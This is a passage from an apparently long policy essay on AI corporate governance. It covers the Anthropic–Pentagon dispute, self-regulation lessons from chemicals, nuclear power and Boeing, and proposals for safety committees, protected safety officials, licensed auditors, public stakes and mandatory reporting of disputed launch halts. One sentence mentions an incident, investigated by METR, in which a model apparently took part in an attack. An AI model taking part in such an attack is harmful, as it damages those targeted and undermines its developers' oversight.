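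Rozenshtein (2026), in *Congress—Not the Pentagon or Anthropic—Should Set Military AI Rules*, sees merit in both the Pentagon's and Anthropic's positions. A company may set conditions on its sales, and the government may buy from someone else. Nobody would want Lockheed Martin to sell the military a fighter jet and then choose its missions. He asks Anthropic's supporters to imagine a future president who wants to stop using xAI's models because that company refuses to help with civil rights enforcement. That president should be able to end the contract. The same principle allows the current administration to drop Claude, but not to stop contractors from using Claude for unrelated work. Rozenshtein later filed a brief supporting Anthropic in court.

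On this view, Anthropic's refusal did not take a decision away from elected officials. It didn't check them either, because the department soon found other suppliers, including OpenAI. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the move was nearly complete. *Don’t Bet That the Pentagon—or Anthropic—Is Acting in the Public Interest* (Schneier on Security, 2026) points out that the department had already installed dozens of open-weight models, which it could use even if every big technology company refused to supply it. The refusal badly hurt the company and kept its product out of two kinds of work, but the government remained free to do that work with other models. Similarly, when a company holds back a dangerous launch, its rivals can still go ahead with their own.

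The dispute is also poor evidence for the value of mission guardians. Amodei led the negotiations, and the court's account of them doesn't mention the trustees. They may have supported him in private, but his own convictions are enough to explain what the company did.

Congress could have settled the question but mostly stayed out of it. By the February deadline, its contribution was apparently a letter from four senators asking the two sides to keep talking, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Anthropic’s Standoff With the Pentagon Is a Test of U.S. Credibility*. Michael's appeal to "what Congress has passed" was weak because Congress had passed few limits on military uses of AI. An article in Lawfare describes the result as "regulation by contract", in which purchasing agreements settle questions that belong in statutes. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military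 AI* (2026) reviews the safeguards for military AI that members of Congress have since proposed. Unlike Anthropic's contract, a statute would bind every supplier and every later defence secretary.

The case should also worry anyone who wants the government to approve AI models before release. With that power, the officials who called Anthropic a radical left company could have delayed its next model and approved a friendlier competitor's. Since June, the president has also been able to dismiss the heads of almost all agencies at will. These risks are a strong argument for keeping some independent judgement inside companies.

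The government's treatment of Anthropic is a weaker argument against giving public authorities any power over releases. The government hurt Anthropic with existing purchasing laws, and the company's trust and charter could not protect it. A court gave it some protection by examining the government's evidence and publishing the reasons for its ruling. But Lin's ruling came six months after Trump's order, and by then the department was well on the way to replacing Claude. A company would need an answer much sooner if an official wrongly blocked its new model.

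## How can law make private governance more reliable?

A company can weaken its own safety rules, and officials with the power to stop it can misuse that power. One way to limit both dangers is to let companies run the checks while a public authority makes sure the checks work. Chemical makers, nuclear plants and Boeing have policed themselves to some degree, with very different results.

### Responsible Care

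The main trade association of the American chemical industry started a safety and environmental programme called Responsible Care in 1989, after the industry's reputation had suffered badly from accidents such as the 1984 gas leak in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. Every member had to adopt six codes containing more than 100 management practices, but each company chose its own targets and graded its own progress. One of the association's board members described its approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes but had never done so.

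In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox tested whether members of a self-regulation programme reduced pollution faster than other companies. They used emissions reports that federal law requires from factories, covering 3,606 plants and about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each plant's emissions with the level expected for its size and type. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members when the programme began, and members then improved more slowly than other firms.

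Members' slower improvement is uncertain, because it was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences between companies. The study better supports the more modest conclusion that membership did not speed up improvement. The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half in those years, but members improved no faster than they had before 1990, while other firms sped up.

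Companies with poor records had much to gain from the programme's good name, and after they joined, nobody outside checked whether they did what it required. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) adds the problem of free riding, in which a company whose failure damages the whole industry's reputation bears only part of the harm.

AI companies' safety frameworks resemble Responsible Care in that each company largely chooses its own targets. A failure of these frameworks would also be harder to detect, because no law makes AI companies publish a yearly measure of danger comparable to the emissions figures that chemical companies must report.

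### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the Three Mile Island accident. Its inspection teams, which include engineers from other companies' plants, grade each plant about every two years, and the industry's chief executives learn one another's grades at a private meeting. Joseph Rees, who wrote a history of the institute, concluded that it had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. His evidence comes from case histories, so it is less systematic than King and Lenox's.

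INPO works alongside a public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which Rees calls a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". The NRC has its own inspectors at every plant and can shut a plant down. According to King and Lenox, INPO twice chose to share its assessment of a plant with the NRC, which in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows why INPO needed the NRC's power to close plants. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years with little effect. In 1987 the NRC closed the plant after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO then took its complaints to the owner's board, and the chief executive left. INPO and the NRC can still both miss a serious danger. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten most of the way through the reactor's steel lid, which neither body had noticed.

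INPO also had an advantage that an AI institute would lack: most operators sold electricity in protected local markets, so they did not lose customers by helping another plant. The leading AI companies are few enough to form a similar body, but they compete fiercely and would not want a rival's engineers near their unreleased models. An AI institute would therefore need inspectors who work for none of the companies.

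### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which Amodei treats as a model for AI regulation, lets manufacturers' employees do much of its certification work. These employees know the aircraft best, and the FAA could not hire enough engineers to check every part itself. From 2009, Boeing selected and managed the employees who did this work on the FAA's behalf.

The 737 MAX had a new system that could push the aircraft's nose down automatically. Boeing made the system much more powerful during development and let a single sensor trigger it, but important FAA officials did not know how far the design had changed. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people.

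Investigators for a U.S. House committee found a 2016 survey of the Boeing employees who did certification work for the FAA. In it, 39% of respondents had felt undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. After the first crash, the FAA's own analysis estimated that the MAX might have about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime without a fix, yet the agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on one. In 2020 Congress required the FAA to approve the employees Boeing chooses and created fines for managers who interfere with them.

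INPO's inspectors did not work for the plant they were judging, and they could take their findings to a regulator with the power to close it. Responsible Care had neither such inspectors nor such a regulator. A powerful regulator also oversaw Boeing's checkers, but their careers depended on Boeing, and the FAA learned too little and acted too late. These cases suggest that private checks work when the checkers are independent of the company and their findings reach an authority able and willing to act. Three industries are a small sample, but the pattern is useful for judging proposals for AI.

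### A mandatory safety committee

*Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) proposes amending state corporate law to require every AI startup to have a board committee on AI safety. The committee would have three members, all independent directors with expertise in the subject. They would review the company's compliance rules, recommend a framework to the full board, and require regular audits.

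The expertise would be an improvement, since Anthropic's safety committee lacked an AI safety specialist when the company filed to go public. But Fan and Nguyen's committee would only review and recommend, so it would be weaker than OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. Fan and Nguyen also present the board's attention to safety as serving shareholders. In the launch example, a committee that served shareholders faithfully would approve the launch despite the 1% risk of disaster.

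A state that wanted to require such a committee would also face a legal obstacle, because American courts normally apply to a company's internal organisation the law of the state where it is incorporated. California therefore could not easily redesign the boards of Anthropic and OpenAI, which are both incorporated in Delaware. If Delaware required the committee, a company could reincorporate in Nevada.

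Congress could close that loophole. Fan and Nguyen base their model on the audit, pay and nominating committees of listed companies, but the federal regulation they cite mainly requires disclosure. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 is a stronger precedent because it led to mandatory independent audit committees at listed companies. These committees hire and oversee the outside auditor, receive complaints from staff and can pay for their own advisers. A federal AI law could give a safety committee similar resources and the power to halt a release, and require its members to consider only public safety.

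The committee could still fail if its members are too deferential. Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud prompted the 2002 law, already had an audit committee chaired by a former accounting professor. Its members were well qualified but did not challenge what managers and the auditor told them. Fan and Nguyen suggest that the venture capital industry's trade association could publish a list of candidates for AI safety committees. A public body would be a better choice to publish the list, since committee members may have to disappoint investors.

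### Protection for internal safety officials

Even good directors depend on employees for information. *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) examined OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that decided which dangers to bring to the company's leaders and board. The chief executive appointed the group's members after consulting the board, and nothing in OpenAI's safety framework protected them from removal. The board was supposed to oversee the chief executive, but it relied for warnings on people whose careers depended on him.

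Caputo proposes that the board ratify appointments to such groups, protect their members from removal, and fund their work with money that does not depend on the company's growth. The model is the Federal Reserve, whose governors serve 14-year terms and whose income does not come from Congress. Caputo wants AI companies to adopt these protections themselves but thinks outside regulation would still be necessary.

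European law protects some officials inside private companies. A company may not dismiss or penalise its data protection officer for doing the job, and a large bank may not remove its head of risk without its supervisory board's approval. An AI law could combine the two rules by allowing only the board to remove the head of safety and requiring it to state its reason and send it to a regulator. The US Supreme Court's ruling in June on the heads of federal agencies would not prevent this, because it concerns the president's power over the executive branch.

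A chief executive could get around the rule by leaving safety officials in their posts but taking away their staff, computing power or access to meetings. The law should therefore protect these too. But protection also makes an incompetent or far too cautious official harder to replace, and may delay useful models. Giving the official a right to be heard by the board, but no veto, would limit that damage.

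### Private inspectors with a public licence

In papers published in 2019 and 2023, the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, proposed "regulatory markets". Government would set the result it wants, such as a maximum level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve it. Every AI company would have to buy supervision from one of them. The private regulators would compete to find better and cheaper methods, and government would check their results and withdraw the licence of any that fell short.

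In the launch example, Congress might set the limit at 0.2%, the risk at which the launch stops benefiting society. Private regulators, which could pay engineers far more than a government agency can, would then work out how to estimate each model's risk and block any model above the limit.

Companies may choose the most lenient private regulator. Credit rating agencies were paid by the banks whose securities they rated, and they gave top grades to many mortgage securities that collapsed in the 2008 financial crisis. Competition between private regulators improves safety only if government is good at catching the lax ones. That is difficult when the harm is a rare catastrophe, because a careless regulator may have a spotless record for years.

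California considered a version of this idea and then greatly weakened it. The early text of SB 813, as summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), would have let the attorney general license private organisations for three years at a time to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone, a court would presume that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. The law firm Pillsbury called this a "certification shield".

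Governor Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. According to the text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must set criteria for "independent verification organizations" by January 2028, but no developer has to hire one. If a victim sues, an audit that followed the state's standards is relevant evidence but does not decide the case. Dropping the shield was probably wise, because an unreliable certificate could have blocked a valid claim. But lawmakers also removed the main reason for a company to seek certification, and they did not make certification mandatory.

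Starting in 2029, a companion law, described in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), bars unregistered auditors from checking AI companies' compliance with state law. Registered auditors may not negotiate for a job with a company while they are auditing it. An earlier draft would also have made them wait 12 months after the audit before taking a job there. The final law has no such waiting period, so an auditor who hopes to join the company can apply the day after the audit ends and has a reason to be lenient during it.

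Unlike California, Illinois will require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028, under its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, signed in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). Developers must publish a redacted report and send it to the state. Skipping the audit can cost $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. In the version the state Senate passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*), auditors can see unredacted documents and must assess whether the staff responsible for safety have enough authority, which could reveal a safety team with no real power.

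But *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that the auditors mainly check whether a company follows its own framework. A company with a lax framework could pass every year. PYMNTS's *Illinois Governor Signs AI Safety Regulation Requiring Yearly LLM Audits* reports that TechNet, an association of technology executives, made nearly the opposite objection. TechNet said auditors would have to make subjective judgements about safety without clear national standards. A public standard would answer both objections.

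Both states forbid fees that depend on the audit's result, but the company still chooses and pays its auditor and can hire a different one the next year. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests a better method. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues worked with Gujarat's pollution regulator, which already required factories to hire private auditors. For a random group of factories, the regulator assigned the auditors, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories reduced their emissions.

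AI evaluators have no standard equipment for measuring the risk of losing control of a model, as Gujarat's auditors had for measuring smoke. They also depend on companies for more than fees. METR, the nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, used about $400,000 of computing credits that OpenAI gave it, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. METR also worked with a model from the same family as the one that took part in the attack. An evaluator that relies on such gifts could lose them after a harsh report, though these facts do not show that METR went easy on OpenAI. A public fund, paid for by a levy on all large developers, could buy the computing power instead.

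### Public supervision of the guardians

Denmark has more than a thousand foundations that own or control businesses, including the one behind Novo Nordisk. A public agency, the Danish Business Authority, supervises them. A foundation needs the agency's approval to change its charter. The agency can also order an investigation and remove board members who prove unfit. It checks whether the board obeys the law and the charter but does not make commercial decisions for it.

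A similar American law could cover any foundation or trust that elects most of an AI developer's directors. It could require Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust to publish its governing agreement and explain why it left a board seat empty for months. It could also require OpenAI's foundation to get a supervisor's approval before giving up control of the company. The foundation would then have to justify the change, whereas now the attorneys general would have to challenge it in court.

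Danish supervisors would find some AI missions hard to enforce. They can tell fairly easily whether a foundation has spent its money on diabetes research, but two honest boards could reach opposite conclusions about whether a launch benefits humanity. Supervisors could still check the procedure, for example by asking whether the guardians saw the test results and had the staff to understand them.

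The law might also discourage companies from having guardians. Google, Meta and xAI have none, so a rule that applied only to guardians would exempt them and burden the two companies that tried something more ambitious. Lawmakers could avoid this by imposing the main safety duties on every large developer and using supervision only to ensure existing guardians do their job.

### A public stake in the companies

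The government could also become a shareholder in AI companies. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenAI proposed a public wealth fund in a policy paper published in April 2026. In July, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had discussed giving the US government 5% of its shares. The Next Web's *OpenAI has reportedly offered Washington a 5% stake worth $42.6bn* (2026) bases its estimate of the stake's value on the company's March valuation of $852 billion. The stake would be worth about $125 for each of 340 million Americans.

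Altman reportedly wants every leading American AI company to give the same 5% share. The fund would resemble Alaska's, which pays residents a yearly dividend from oil wealth, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a compulsory version that would take 50% of large AI companies' stock. Neither the White House nor OpenAI had confirmed the terms of the 5% plan when the report appeared. According to The Next Web, the stake's voting rights were unsettled, and it was unclear whether Congress would have to approve the plan.

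A stake would share the profits of AI more widely, which is a reasonable goal, but it would do little for safety. Suppose the fund owned 5% of the company in the launch example and cared only about its returns. The risk at which it would stop supporting the launch is:

(5% × $10 billion) ÷ (5% × $500 billion) = 2%.

The percentages cancel out, so the fund would accept the same risk as every other shareholder, even with a 50% stake. The public would be better protected only if the fund's managers had to count the harm to everyone else and had enough votes to act on it. At OpenAI, 5% of the ordinary shares would carry very little power, because the foundation appoints the directors.

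The stake could even weaken regulation. Officials who delayed a model would lower the value of the government's own shares, and voters who received a dividend might resent the delay. WinBuzzer's *OpenAI Pitches Government Stake Ahead of IPO* (2026) reports experts' concern that ownership would blur the government's roles as shareholder and regulator. Tom's Hardware reports that talk of the 5% stake emerged days after Washington delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The timing does not prove that OpenAI wanted to win goodwill, but regulators should not have to question whether it did.

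If lawmakers want the government to control some company decisions through ownership, they could use a golden share, which has little financial value but carries a veto over specified decisions. The US government obtained one in U.S. Steel in 2025, when a Japanese company bought the steelmaker. A golden share in an AI company could let the government block releases that failed a public safety test. It would also give the president direct power over each company, with the dangers that Anthropic's dispute with the Defense Department revealed. A statute that applied the same test to every developer and allowed a quick appeal would be safer.

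### When managers dispute a halt

Apart from the golden share, these proposals would give a company better overseers but do not settle what happens when managers refuse to accept the overseers' decision. Suppose the invented company has a safety committee that can halt a release. The committee sees the estimate of a 1% chance of disaster and stops the launch. The chief executive thinks the real risk is 0.1% and warns that a rival will launch within a month.

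The law could let the company keep the dispute to itself, or it could require the company to report the dispute to a regulator within 72 hours, the deadline New York and Illinois use for safety incidents, and wait another 14 days before launching over the committee's objection.

| | No duty to report | Duty to report |
|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | The committee halts the launch | The same |
| Day 3 | Managers ask the board to overrule it | The committee and the managers each send the regulator their reasons and test results |
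| Day 10 | The board replaces one member, and the new majority lifts the halt | The board may do the same but must report it, while the regulator asks for another test |
| Day 17 | The model is already on sale, and customers know nothing of the dispute | The regulator lets the launch go ahead or uses its powers to stop it |

Without the duty, the public depends on the committee members' courage and on a board that may want the $10 billion, though an Illinois auditor might discover the dispute a year later. The duty still allows the board to disagree with its committee, but the board has to defend its decision to somebody who does not work for the company.

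The wait has a cost if the managers are right. At a risk of 0.1%, the launch is worth $5 billion to society ($10 billion minus 0.1% of $5 trillion). At 1%, it would leave society $40 billion worse off on average. Suppose that the delay costs $1 billion, that the regulator can work out who is right, and that the managers would otherwise get their way. Reporting saves $40 billion when the committee is right and wastes $1 billion when it is wrong. It is worthwhile if the committee is right in more than:

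$1 billion ÷ $41 billion = 2.4% of disputes.

If the regulator recognised only half of the committee's correct objections, the figure would rise to about 5%. The duty would therefore be worthwhile even with a somewhat overcautious committee and a mediocre regulator, as long as the regulator could stop the launch. The regulator would add little if it could only file the report.

Neither the incident categories in California's law nor the list in the Illinois bill covers a disagreement of this kind. Securities law comes closer, since it requires a listed company to disclose within four business days that a director has resigned over a disagreement about how the company operates. A member of Anthropic's safety committee could therefore alert the public by resigning in protest, but the committee would lose the person who objected. Auditors of listed companies have a better option. If an auditor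 finds a serious illegal act and the board does not deal with it, the board must tell the Securities and Exchange Commission within one business day, and if the board fails to, the auditor must.

An AI law could copy that rule by making the committee's chair personally responsible for reporting if the company does not. It would also have to define a dispute carefully. The chair of OpenAI's SSC says the committee has rarely needed a formal request to delay a model. If only a formal halt triggered a report, managers and committee members would both have a reason to keep their disagreements informal. A better trigger would be any written safety objection from a committee member that managers decline to act on.

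The reports would contain trade secrets and could give hostile officials material to use against a company. The law should keep the reports confidential at first, let only the safety regulator use them, and allow the company to launch if the regulator has not acted by the deadline. It could also require the regulator to publish a short account of each dispute after a year, so the public could see how often committees objected and who won.
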